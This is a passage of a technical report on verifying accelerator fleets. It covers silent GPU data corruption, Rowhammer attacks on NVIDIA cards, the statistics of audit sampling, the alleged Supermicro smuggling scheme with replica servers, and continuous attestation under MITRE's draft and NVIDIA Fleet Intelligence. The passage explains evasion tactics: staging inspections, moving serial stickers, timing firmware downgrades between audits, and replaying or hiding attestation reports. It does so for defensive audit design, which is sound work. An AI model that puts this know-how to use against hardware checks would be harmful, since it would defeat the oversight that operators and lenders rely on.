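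Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 such GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Their error counts, clock speeds and temperatures matched those of healthy chips, so even an honest host would have reported nothing unusual. Some GPUs failed every time the researchers repeated the calculation that had exposed them, and the rarest error appeared about once in 100 million repeats. Many failed only with particular operations or ranges of numbers. Synthetic tests, which don't use the real workload, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

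A chip's age also matters. Only a quarter of the faults were found during burn-in, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. These shares are rough because they come from only 23 chips, but they are a good reason not to assume that a chip that passed on delivery will stay healthy.

Passing tests after a restart does not prove that a chip is healthy. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that had failed a diagnostic for faulty memory, and it then passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the diagnostic found the same fault. The inventory should therefore keep a fault on the chip's record even if the chip later passes.

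Operators have several ways to catch these errors during real work. One is a checksum. Suppose the GPU multiplies two matrices, A and B, to get C. If **1** is a column of ones, then

C**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the result. The right side reaches the same totals with much less computation, because B**1** is a single column. If the totals differ, either the GPU made a mistake or rounding caused the difference. Modern training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding differences are common. Aegis, a system by Lei and colleagues, reduces these differences by adding up the results before the GPU rounds them. It then repeats the suspicious calculation when the GPU is idle and confirms a fault only if the two results differ in at least one bit.

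Training software calculates some values twice to save memory, and Aegis also compares the two results. This simple check found 12 of the 18 incidents that Aegis caught in 35 million GPU-hours. The incidents came from 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of them caused a visible failure in training. Aegis slowed training by just 0.86%, partly because it ran the checksums on only a sample of operations. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the calculations it checks.

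Another approach is to repeat the job that went wrong. Zheng and colleagues run the same training step, with the same data, on separate groups of GPUs and look for the first difference. This works only if healthy GPUs give bit-for-bit identical results. Ensuring that takes some effort, because even a change in the network's layout can alter the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Finding the suspect group takes hours. The job can then resume without that group, and confirming which GPU is defective takes up to another hour.

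A server's GPUs can also check each other. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta does this with AMD's MI350X, treating a GPU as suspect when it disagrees with all the others in the server. Meta uses the same check during burn-in, where it catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's field-health tool.

Single flipped bits are easy to simulate, but they don't represent all of these errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults inside a GPU's logic and found that single-bit flips were a minority. Memory can't be ruled out as a source either. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues exclude ECC-protected memory as a source of their incidents, but Lei and colleagues, on another team, traced one to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC should have caught.

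### How many faults arise in a quarter

Salpekar and colleagues give the most useful base rate, from a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78% of them. The example fleet has 1,024 servers, and a quarter has about 91 days:

2.3 × 1.024 × 91 ≈ 214 interruptions

Hardware would cause about 167 of those. The calculation assumes that Meta's servers also hold eight GPUs each and that the fleet is used as heavily as Meta's.

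Other published rates give quite different answers. The highest comes from *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a newly installed system of more than 1,600 accelerators.

| Published rate | Scaled to 8,192 chips over 91 days |
|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs: 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 214 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs: one failure every 18 minutes | 596 |
| B200 cluster, 504 GPUs: 17 failures in 55 days | 457 |
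| Newly installed accelerators, more than 1,600: 5.52 disruptions a day | Up to 2,572 |
| ByteDance, 35 million GPU-hours: 13 GPUs with silent corruption | 7 |

The first four rows count events, not broken chips, and one bad machine can cause many events. In Meta's job, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers, and some took days to trace. The rows also differ in what counts as a failure and in the age of the hardware. I would plan for several hundred events a quarter in a settled fleet and far more in a new one. Even the lowest event rate in the table is more than two a day, and many of those faults will have appeared and cleared before a quarterly inspector arrives.

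Memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's job, at 23%, followed by PCIe devices at 18%. Faulty GPU computation used to be the most common cause but is now fourth. In records from 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs, Kalbarczyk, Iyer and their co-authors found that the average time between memory errors was 3.2 times shorter on an H100 than on an A100, although other critical parts had become more reliable.

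Network links need a separate estimate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches at Alibaba fail each month. With one link per accelerator, the example fleet would lose about 14 links in a quarter. The closest evidence for the fleet's AMD servers comes from Meta, where the MI350X's training-failure rate has more than halved from its peak and is approaching that of Meta's NVIDIA fleet.

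Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. This older figure, which is still cited, scales to about 353 a quarter, within the range of the newer data.

### Memory errors that an attacker causes

Attackers can also cause memory errors deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows it is not allowed to change. Researchers at the University of Toronto have published three such attacks on NVIDIA GPUs since July 2025.

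In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card, while ECC was off. One well-placed flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. Turning on ECC stopped the attack, but it slowed AI workloads by 3 to 10% and used about 6.5% of the card's memory.

In the second attack, *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used flipped bits to gain access to other programs' GPU memory and then control of the host. They also reduced models' accuracy to as little as 0% by tampering with the code that runs the models, not with their weights. The attack again required ECC to be off, but two cloud providers were renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

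The third attack, GPUThor, published in August 2026, defeated ECC, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the GPU until it was reset. They also took control of the host. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The paper shows flipped bits on all four cards, but it demonstrates the takeover with ECC on only for the A6000, because the provider of the other three offered no way to enable ECC.

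None of these papers shows an attack on the chips in the example fleet. The 2025 tests found no flips on the A100, which uses a different type of memory called HBM. The 2026 tests found none on the A30, another HBM card, or on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR memory. The H100, H200, B200 and AMD's Instinct accelerators all use HBM, but the researchers report no tests on them, which is weaker evidence of safety than a test that found no flips. Newer HBM also corrects errors inside the memory chips. This can repair single flips and hide them from researchers, but several flips together might still get through.

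Health monitoring can help reveal an attack, since a sudden jump in corrected errors or replaced rows may be the first sign. But monitoring can't show whether a worn part or a hostile program caused the jump. An attacker can even use up a healthy card's spare rows until the card reports itself as defective. Lin and colleagues add that silent errors don't trigger row replacement, and that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

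The inventory should therefore record a few settings for each GPU:

| Setting or reading | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model and memory type | All the flips in these papers occurred in GDDR6 memory |
| System-level ECC on or off, and the source of that reading | ECC stopped the first two attacks and makes the third harder |
| How tenants share the GPU | Attacks on another tenant's data need both tenants' data in the same part of memory |
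| Whether the host's IOMMU, which limits the host memory a device can reach, is on | It blocks some routes from the GPU to the host, though not all |
| Error counts, replaced rows and the replacement-failure flag, each with a time | A sudden change needs an explanation |

The ECC setting can be read through the BMC as well as the host, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, so an operator can compare the two readings. A vulnerability scanner may miss the cards affected by GPUThor. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told its members that GPUThor has no CVE number, the public identifier these scanners usually look for. The operator has to search the inventory by model and memory type instead.

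## What a periodic audit catches and what it misses

In a periodic audit, someone inspects the hardware in person. The result applies only to the chips the auditor checked, at the time of the check. The audit can miss a problem that is brief, affects chips outside the sample, or starts after the visit. An operator who knows the date in advance can also hide a problem.

### How an audit works

Suppose a bank has lent money against the example fleet and sends an auditor once a year. The audit might go like this:

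1. The bank and the auditor agree on the scope: whether the accelerators on the invoices exist, whether they are where the inventory puts them and what firmware they run. They leave out health, so a fleet with 300 faulty chips could pass.
2. The auditor gives the operator two weeks' notice. The operator needs some warning to arrange escorts and move jobs off the servers that the auditor will open.
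3. The auditor picks 100 chips at random from the inventory and looks for each one on the floor, which can reveal listed chips that are missing. The auditor also picks some chips on the floor and looks them up in the inventory, which can reveal chips that nobody listed, though only in the rooms the auditor enters.
4. In each server, the auditor reads the serial number on the board's tag and compares it with the inventory and with the number that software reports. The auditor reads the firmware versions at the same time.
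5. The auditor checks the documents, such as invoices, the manufacturer's shipping list, repair tickets, retirement records and the leases on the buildings.
6. The auditor writes a report that lists the chips checked, the mismatches and the dates.

If the visit ends on 19 June and the report arrives on 10 July, its newest evidence is three weeks old. Details may also be lost when others summarize the report. The auditor might write that 99 of the 100 sampled chips were in their recorded slots, and a year later the bank's file might record only that the fleet passed.

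### Problems that come and go

Suppose an intruder loads an old, vulnerable firmware version onto a GPU, uses it to steal data and restores the approved version six hours later. Let d be the time the problem lasts and T the interval between audits. If the auditor reads that GPU once, at a random time in the interval, then

chance of catching the problem = d / T, when d is less than T

The table applies this to the six-hour downgrade. The last column instead covers a change that nobody reverses, such as the theft of a chip. If the change happens at a random time between audits spaced T apart, the average delay before the next audit is T/2 and the longest is T.

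| Interval between checks | Chance of catching a six-hour downgrade | Average delay in finding a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.07% | 6 months |
| One quarter | 0.27% | 6.5 weeks |
| One week | 3.6% | 3.5 days |
| One day | 25% | 12 hours |
| One hour | Certain | 30 minutes |

A longer visit does not improve these odds, because an auditor who spends five days on site still reads each chip only once. Repeated attacks are a little easier to catch, because the chance of detection equals the share of time the GPU spends in the bad state. If the intruder downgrades the GPU for six hours every month, that share is 72 hours out of 8,760, so a yearly audit has a 0.8% chance of catching the attack.

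Even these figures are generous, since they assume that the auditor reads the affected GPU and that the intruder doesn't know when the auditor is coming. If only one of the fleet's 8,192 GPUs has the old firmware and the auditor reads 100 of them, the chance of catching a single six-hour downgrade in a yearly audit falls to about one in 120,000. An intruder who knows the audit date can choose another week, which reduces the chance to zero.

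The auditor might still find traces, such as an unexplained restart in the server's log. But an intruder who can change firmware can often edit that log too, unless the server sends copies elsewhere.

### How many chips to read

Lasting changes can also escape if the sample is too small. Suppose someone has swapped 20 of the fleet's 8,192 chips for cheaper ones. With N chips in the fleet, K of them swapped, and a random sample of n, the chance that the sample contains none of the swapped chips is

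C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)ᴷ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The approximation treats each swapped chip as having a separate chance of n/N of being in the sample. For a sample of 100 it gives

(1 − 100/8,192)²⁰ ≈ 0.78

The audit therefore misses all 20 swaps about 78% of the time. The auditor has to read about 1,140 chips, or 14% of the fleet, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip has been swapped, the auditor has to read 7,783 chips, or 95% of the fleet, for the same chance of finding it.

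By the same formula, an auditor who reads 100 chips and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 240 chips in the fleet have been swapped. A report that says "no exceptions found" should include that limit. It should also say how the auditor identified each chip, because scanning only the labels on the outside of the servers would not reveal a swapped chip inside, however large the sample.

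Swapped chips are likely to be clustered, since a thief with ten minutes in a server room would probably empty two or three servers rather than take one chip from each of 20. This clustering makes no difference if the auditor picks individual chips at random, but those 100 chips will be in about 96 different servers. Opening a server is most of the work, so auditors may prefer to pick whole servers and read all eight chips in each.

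| What the auditor reads | Servers opened | Chance of missing all 20 if they are in 20 servers | Chance of missing all 20 if they are in three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random chips | About 96 | 78% | 78% |
| All eight chips in 13 random servers | 13 | 77% | 96% |
| All eight chips in 96 random servers | 96 | 14% | 74% |

The audit in the second row reads about as many chips as the one in the first with far less work, but it does much worse against a thief who empties whole servers. The audit in the third row opens as many servers as the first and does better in both cases, so an auditor who has already opened a server should read everything in it. Even then, swaps are harder to find when they are clustered. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor has to open 142 servers if the 20 chips are in 20 servers, and 647 if they are in three.

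Small samples work much better when a large share of the hardware is missing. BNN Bloomberg's *Taiwan charges nine over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over AI servers sent to mainland China. The indictment alleges that 74 of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips ended up there, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. If that is right, an auditor who asked to see five of the 130, chosen at random, would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one missing server. Hiding the loss would then have required a substitute server to show the auditor.

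### Staged inspections

Advance notice of an audit gives an operator time to correct whatever problems it can. Suppose an operator has been running old firmware on its Blackwell servers, and each takes 96 minutes to restore, by NVIDIA's timing. With two weeks' notice, it could restore 210 servers even if it worked on one at a time. It could also bring back chips it had lent to another site. No sample would reveal either problem, because both would be fixed before the visit.

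Chips that have left the country are harder to bring back. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and the defendants arranged for servers to go on to China without a licence.

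The indictment describes three inspections, which Gerut (2026) details in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. Supermicro's compliance team began the first in late 2024, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" internal auditor to carry it out.

The second audit, in August 2025, was meant to be stricter. Sun and Chang allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with non-working replica servers. The Justice Department says there were thousands, while Gerut says hundreds. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that one of the auditors was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, and that Sun sent that auditor photos and videos of the staged servers. The count came to 2,107 units in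 three warehouses.

The US Department of Commerce planned the third inspection for December 2025. EconoTimes reports that a recording from the day before shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The Justice Department says the stickers went onto both the boxes and the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the federal inspector's questions under a false name, claiming to work for the buyer's law firm.

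*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also describes an allegation that Chang helped produce fake leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its servers.

No court has yet ruled on the dummy servers. In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts, covering export control violations, smuggling, defrauding the country and obstructing justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun admitted helping to divert servers, but it still treats the dummies as an allegation. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

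On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. He and Chang are fugitives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new indictment also includes the allegation about replica servers, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

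Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the schemes appear to have deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team, though the company has an obvious interest in presenting itself as a victim. The Justice Department says only that the dummies were part of an attempt to pass the federal inspection, so it is unclear whether they fooled the inspector.

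If the allegations are true, more frequent audits or bigger samples would have made little difference. The buyer faced three inspections in little more than a year, and one of them counted 2,107 units. Replicas could pass the count because it relied on boxes and stickers rather than signed reports, which a replica can't produce.

An auditor could therefore have chosen five units at random, started them and requested signed reports from their GPUs. If half of the units were replicas, the chance of picking at least one was 97%. An ordinary warehouse may not have enough power for an eight-GPU server, so the auditor might have had to accompany the five units to a test bench. If the operator refused to allow this, the auditor could have recorded the refusal in the audit report.

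The auditor also needs to compare the signed identifiers with a list from the manufacturer and reject duplicates. Otherwise an operator with three warehouses could move a few real servers between them overnight and show the same servers at each site. Similarly, the auditor should confirm a lease with the landlord and not rely on the tenant's copy.

Supermicro's board had also conducted an earlier investigation, in 2024, of 11 export transactions that the company's departing accounting auditor, EY, had flagged (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). According to Supermicro, the investigator found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export rules. The alleged scheme was running for part of that year.

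The review may still have been correct, because all 11 transactions may have been lawful. But they were not a random sample, so the sampling formula doesn't apply, and 11 clean transactions were weak evidence about the company's other exports.

### After the auditor leaves

Even an honest operator's well-designed audit can be out of date by the time people use the result. A tenant who rents a server in September based on a June audit is assuming that nothing changed during three months in which nobody checked. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. An attacker can make a change during that gap and, if the change is reversible, undo it before the next audit.

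Most of the changes will be innocent. Salpekar and colleagues' figures for Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs imply about 167 hardware interruptions a quarter in the example fleet, or about 55 in the 30 days after an audit. Technicians would fix some of these by replacing a GPU or a whole tray. If a technician forgets to update the inventory, the audited list is wrong within weeks. The next yearly audit will find several such mistakes together, and nobody will remember how they happened.

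An audit result can also become wrong even if nothing in the fleet changes. Suppose the auditor confirms on 19 June that the Hopper servers run approved firmware, and on 1 August a researcher publishes a serious flaw in that version. Every chip still returns the same measurements, but the firmware is no longer acceptable.

In July 2026, an auditor could reasonably have treated error correction as an adequate defence against the known attacks on some of NVIDIA's workstation cards. GPUThor, a memory attack published that August, showed that the same cards were vulnerable even with error correction on. Revoking a device certificate similarly changes what the relying party should accept without changing the chip.

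The operator can deal with much of this without another visit if the auditor recorded each chip's exact firmware version, memory type and settings, not just a "pass". The operator can then search those records on the day a new flaw becomes public. But an audit of 100 chips supplies these details only for those 100, so the operator has to rely on its own inventory for the other 8,092.

### What a visit can establish that software cannot

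Despite these gaps, some facts are hard to establish without a site visit. A chip in a storeroom sends no telemetry and signs no attestations. An auditor can open the box, read the tag and, if in doubt, ask the operator to install the chip in a working server. The auditor can also notice a rack that isn't on the plan, but can't determine from a visit whether there are more chips elsewhere.

Seals are especially useful because they preserve evidence between visits. Suppose the auditor puts a numbered, tamper-evident seal across the lid of each server. If someone opens a server for six hours in November, the auditor can find the broken seal the following June. The seal gives the yearly visit a good chance of catching an event that it would otherwise have only a 0.07% chance of catching.

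This works only if the seal is hard to copy or reattach. An ordinary sticker is neither, as the hair dryer in the Supermicro indictment illustrates. EconoTimes reports that in a separate Houston case, prosecutors allege a warehouse replaced NVIDIA's markings on goods with labels from a nonexistent brand. Seals also don't reveal firmware changes, which an administrator can make without opening the lid.

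Workers in the building can tell an auditor things that no device records. If the August 2025 inspection really took about 100 workers, then about 100 people knew somebody had arranged the warehouse for a visit. An auditor who talks to a few of them separately, without a manager in the room, might learn more than from a second count. Interviews can also uncover ordinary carelessness, such as unrecorded repairs.

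An auditor can also judge whether to trust the people who supply the evidence. Gerut reports that when EY resigned as Supermicro's accounting auditor in 2024, it wrote that it could no longer rely on management. EY's concern was the company's accounts, not its exports, but an automatic check of serial numbers would not have produced such a warning.

If an operator already collects evidence automatically, the most valuable part of an audit may be testing the system that collects it. With permission from someone senior, the auditor makes changes without telling the staff who watch the alerts, and times the response. The auditor might pull a GPU from a spare server, load an older approved firmware version on a machine that has no tenant, or switch off a host agent to see whether anyone notices that its reports have stopped.

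If the auditor makes 20 test changes and the system catches them all, the system could still be missing up to 14% of such changes, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 5% takes 59 successful tests in a row. These estimates apply only to the kinds of changes tested, so testing only with missing chips gives little evidence about whether the system would catch altered firmware.

The last advantage is that a person inspecting the hardware with a torch and a scanner doesn't depend on the host agent, whose readings a dishonest administrator can alter. But the inspector must also be independent. In the first two Supermicro inspections, the auditors worked for the company selling the servers, and one allegedly accepted the buyer's hospitality.

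Somebody also has to act on what auditors find. Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew and put some shipments on hold, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Even careful auditing may change nothing if the auditor reports to the sales department, so the bank in the example should choose and pay the auditor itself and receive the report directly.

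### What surprise visits and larger samples recover

A surprise visit mainly prevents staging, because an operator can't build 2,000 replicas or restore 210 servers while an inspector waits. The contract has to give the auditor a right of entry within an hour or two, at any site and on any day. Tenants may object to strangers near their servers, and the operator can't shut down a busy machine without warning. A reasonable compromise is to count and seal the hardware at once, so that nobody can change the contents unnoticed, and then open the chosen servers over the next few days as their jobs finish.

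The date also has to stay unpredictable. If the contract promises one surprise visit per calendar year and the auditor comes in March, the operator knows there won't be another until January. The auditor can avoid this by drawing lots every morning, with a 1 in 365 chance of a visit that day, so the operator can't use the date of the last visit to predict the next one.

Unpredictability has a price, because irregular visits leave some long gaps:

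| Schedule, averaging one visit a year | Can the operator predict a safe period? | Average delay in finding a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Same date every year | Yes, the whole year apart from that date | 6 months |
| One random date in each calendar year | Yes, from the visit to the end of the year | 7 months |
| Lots drawn every day | No | 12 months |

The bank can combine the first and last rows, with a fixed yearly visit for the full count and a few random visits to discourage staging.

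A larger sample is more likely to catch lasting changes that affect a small part of the fleet. Increasing the sample from 100 chips to 1,140 raises the chance of finding at least one of the 20 swaps from 22% to 95%. The auditor may not need to sample running NVIDIA GPUs that support attestation, since software can collect a signed report from every one during the visit. That would leave more time to open the AMD servers and the boxes in the storeroom, where the evidence is weaker.

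Neither remedy helps much with short events. An auditor who made a surprise visit every month and collected a signed report from every GPU would still miss the six-hour downgrade more than 99% of the time. To have an even chance of catching it, the auditor would have to check every GPU every 12 hours.

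## Setting up continuous reporting

Hourly checks of every GPU would catch the six-hour firmware downgrade, but no auditor can visit that often. In continuous reporting, software collects and checks evidence from the fleet at short, stated intervals. The intervals need to be stated because a "continuous" product may read temperatures every minute but check firmware only once a day.

### MITRE's draft framework

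Spina and colleagues, whose objection to checks made only at boot came up earlier, propose a replacement for workloads that run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The authors come from MITRE and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, and their May 2026 version is still a draft for public review. It divides the work among six roles, shown here for a Blackwell server that a tenant rents:

| Role in the draft | Job | In the example |
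|---|---|---|
| Target machine | Runs the workload and produces evidence | The tenant's confidential virtual machine and its GPUs |
| Measurement data gatherer | Collects the evidence | A program inside the virtual machine |
| Reference data gatherer | Fetches the reference values | A program that downloads NVIDIA's manifests and the tenant's list of approved software |
| Appraiser | Compares the two | The verifier |
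| Publisher | Signs the results and sends them out | A reporting service in a TEE |
| Enterprise validator | Acts on the results | The relying party, such as the tenant's key server |

The verifier runs inside the machine's trusted execution environment (TEE) or right beside it. Checking the kernel, the core of the operating system, can mean examining gigabytes of memory. Sending all that out every minute would be impractical and would reveal a lot about the tenant's software, so only the signed result leaves the machine. However, a misconfigured or altered verifier could sign a passing result for a machine that should fail, so the draft recommends including a hash of the verifier's configuration in the evidence.

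The evidence comes in three layers:

| Layer | Question | Main evidence | When the system collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with known-good firmware? | Signed hardware reports and start-up measurements | Mainly at boot or deployment |
| 2. Image | Is the loaded software what the tenant intended? | Hashes and signatures of containers and models | At boot and when containers start or change |
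| 3. Runtime | Has anything changed since then? | Kernel tables, loaded modules, new processes, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

The framework's 60-second default applies only to the third layer, which monitors software on the host processor. GPU attestation belongs to the first layer, in a section that the draft labels "informative", meaning it is guidance, not a requirement. That section sets no interval for GPU reports, so a supplier that cites the 60-second default hasn't promised to attest GPUs every minute. The section leaves each operator to account for the effect of frequent reports in capacity planning.

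The GPU section says that if one GPU fails a check, the whole server fails and immediately loses its access to keys. The published result must include the total number of GPUs and the verdict for each, so a relying party can notice if an eight-GPU server sends only seven reports. Runtime checks can return an "alert" that leaves access in place while someone investigates, but platform checks can only pass or fail.

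Operators don't have to adopt all three layers. The draft's "Hardware" profile covers only the first and doesn't require a publisher, while the "Full" profile adds the other two, so a tenant should ask which profile a provider follows. The draft leaves attestation of training jobs that span several servers to future work.

### Rules against replay, silence and false reports

Regular reports create new ways to cheat. An intruder could resend an old pass, block a failure or take over the publisher. Suppose the Blackwell server reports every 60 seconds. The draft's safeguards would work as follows:

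1. When the publisher starts, it creates a signing key inside a TEE. The attestation evidence includes a hash of the matching public key, so the relying party can confirm where the key is before accepting any results.
2. Each result carries the machine's identifier, the verdict, the time and a sequence number that rises with every message. The publisher signs all four together.
3. The relying party remembers the last number it accepted. If that was 4,181, it rejects 4,181 and anything lower, so a saved pass from this morning is useless.
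4. If the machine sends no evidence for two intervals, here two minutes, the publisher declares a failure. The relying party also runs its own timer and stops trusting the machine if the publisher itself goes silent.
5. After a reboot or crash, the sequence starts again. The relying party drops all trust from the old session and requires a complete attestation before it accepts the new one.
6. The relying party can request a check at any time, for example after a researcher publishes a firmware flaw. This check uses the same evidence and rules as a scheduled one.

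The timestamp in step 2 matters most after a reboot, when the sequence restarts from a low number. A message saved early in the previous session could then have a plausible sequence number, but its timestamp would be wrong.

Two of these rules need adjusting for GPUs. An administrator can reset a GPU without rebooting the server, so the operator should also require a new attestation after a GPU reset. If the operator attests GPUs once a day, waiting for two silent intervals takes two days, so the server needs to send a separate signal every minute or so to show that it is still reporting.

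The last safeguard is against a dishonest publisher, which can't forge the evidence because it doesn't have the machine's hardware key, but could hide a failure. The draft therefore calls for a public log that people can add to but not edit. If the log records a failure and the publisher told the relying party "pass", the mismatch shows that the publisher lied.

Spina and colleagues call this proof irrefutable, which is too strong because the draft doesn't say which role writes to the log. If the publisher does, it can leave the failure out of both places, so the verifier should write the entries itself. With one entry per server per minute, the example fleet would also add about 1.5 million entries a day to the log, and anyone who could link them to the company could follow its failures.

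### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence is a service that has been generally available since May 2026. An agent on each server streams telemetry to a dashboard that NVIDIA hosts. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent uses less than 100 MB of memory and less than 1% of processor time. It only reads data and doesn't change the server's settings.

By default, the agent checks health and sends telemetry every minute, updates the inventory every hour and attests the GPUs every 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. Operators can shorten the inventory and attestation intervals to five minutes, or turn either function off.

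Each export includes metrics and events from the past minute by default. An operator that changes the export interval to two minutes should also lengthen this lookback period, or half the readings might never leave the server.

For attestation, the agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's remote verification service, which returns a pass or fail result to the dashboard. NVIDIA says these integrity checks run daily or on demand, so "real-time" in its announcement refers only to the telemetry.

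Fleet Intelligence launched with support for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Version 1.4 added some older data-centre GPUs, including the A100, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, it also applies only to systems outside confidential mode, so a tenant who uses that mode to protect a model has to arrange attestation separately. MITRE's draft is written for machines with a TEE, so the two systems largely cover different machines.

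In the example fleet, Fleet Intelligence would monitor the 7,168 Hopper and Blackwell accelerators (87.5% of the fleet) and attest the 3,072 Blackwells (37.5%), provided none of them is in confidential mode.

The other 1,024 accelerators, from AMD, need a second system. The operator can collect their telemetry through AMD's management library and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), but the AMD and Google documents described earlier don't give customers enough information to verify a signed report from an Instinct accelerator or a TPU. The operator can see everything in one place by running its own database, because NVIDIA's agent can also send telemetry to other systems that accept OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data.

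#### What the dashboard can miss

Since version 1.4, the agent has sent a dedicated signal with every export to show that it is running. Operators no longer have to wait two days to notice a silent server, but the signal doesn't show that attestation is still happening. Someone with administrator access could turn attestation off and leave the agent running. The operator should therefore set alarms on both the agent's signal and the age of each GPU's last valid attestation.

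The release notes also describe faults in the reporting itself, all since fixed:

- If one GPU in a server was invisible to NVIDIA's management library, the agent failed to send its initial information about the whole machine.
- A hung driver could stop the agent's exports.
- The service reported duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs.
- Some GPUs still appeared as "up" after memory errors.

The first two stopped a machine from reporting just when it had a problem, so the operator should treat silence as a possible fault. The last two produced wrong information while the machine kept reporting. Comparing the dashboard with the inventory would catch duplicate serial numbers, but detecting a false "up" status requires a test. The agent has an optional fault-injection feature for this, which is off by default.

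The service compares each machine's driver and video BIOS versions with NVIDIA's security bulletins, so unlike a periodic audit, it can show a newly announced flaw on the dashboard without another inspection. But it identifies flaws by CVE number, so it may miss one that has no number, as was the case with GPUThor.

#### Signed inventory reports

Fleet Intelligence can also export an inventory report that NVIDIA signs. According to NVIDIA, a valid signature proves that the service produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that every entry is true, because much of the information comes from the agent, which could report false readings if its host were compromised.

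The grouping by site has the same weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the operator gives the agent the "compute zone", meaning the physical or cloud location, during enrolment. So the zone is declared evidence, even if it later appears on NVIDIA's dashboard.

The recipient of a report can detect later edits, but NVIDIA doesn't publish the signatures in a public log, so the recipient can't check there whether NVIDIA issued a different version to someone else. This risk is small for most customers, and keeping fleet reports out of a public log protects their privacy.

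The reports are more useful for tracking departures. According to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, they include when each server enrolled and when it was removed, whether by a person or automatically by the service. An auditor can ask what happened to each server that left the list.

### What frequent checks cost

If every chip in the example fleet could produce a signed report, attesting all 8,192 once a minute would take about 137 checks a second, or 11.8 million a day. Even a very reliable system would produce many false failures at that volume. These could occur when a driver hangs, a nonce expires during a delay or a verifier can't reach NVIDIA's service.

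If one check in 100,000 fails for no good reason, the fleet gets these results:

| Interval | Checks per second | Checks per day | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 137 | 11,796,480 | 118 a day |
| Five minutes | 27 | 2,359,296 | 24 a day |
| One hour | 2.3 | 196,608 | 2 a day |
| One day | 0.09 | 8,192 | One every 12 days |

The error rate is an assumption, and an operator should replace it with the rate it measures in a trial. False failures rise in proportion to the number of checks, whatever the rate.

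Checking more often produces more false failures, but the number of real attacks stays the same. If someone tampers with one GPU a year, daily checks would produce about 30 false failures for that one real case, while checks every minute would produce about 43,000, or 118 a day. People who have to investigate that many false alarms will soon start closing them without looking.

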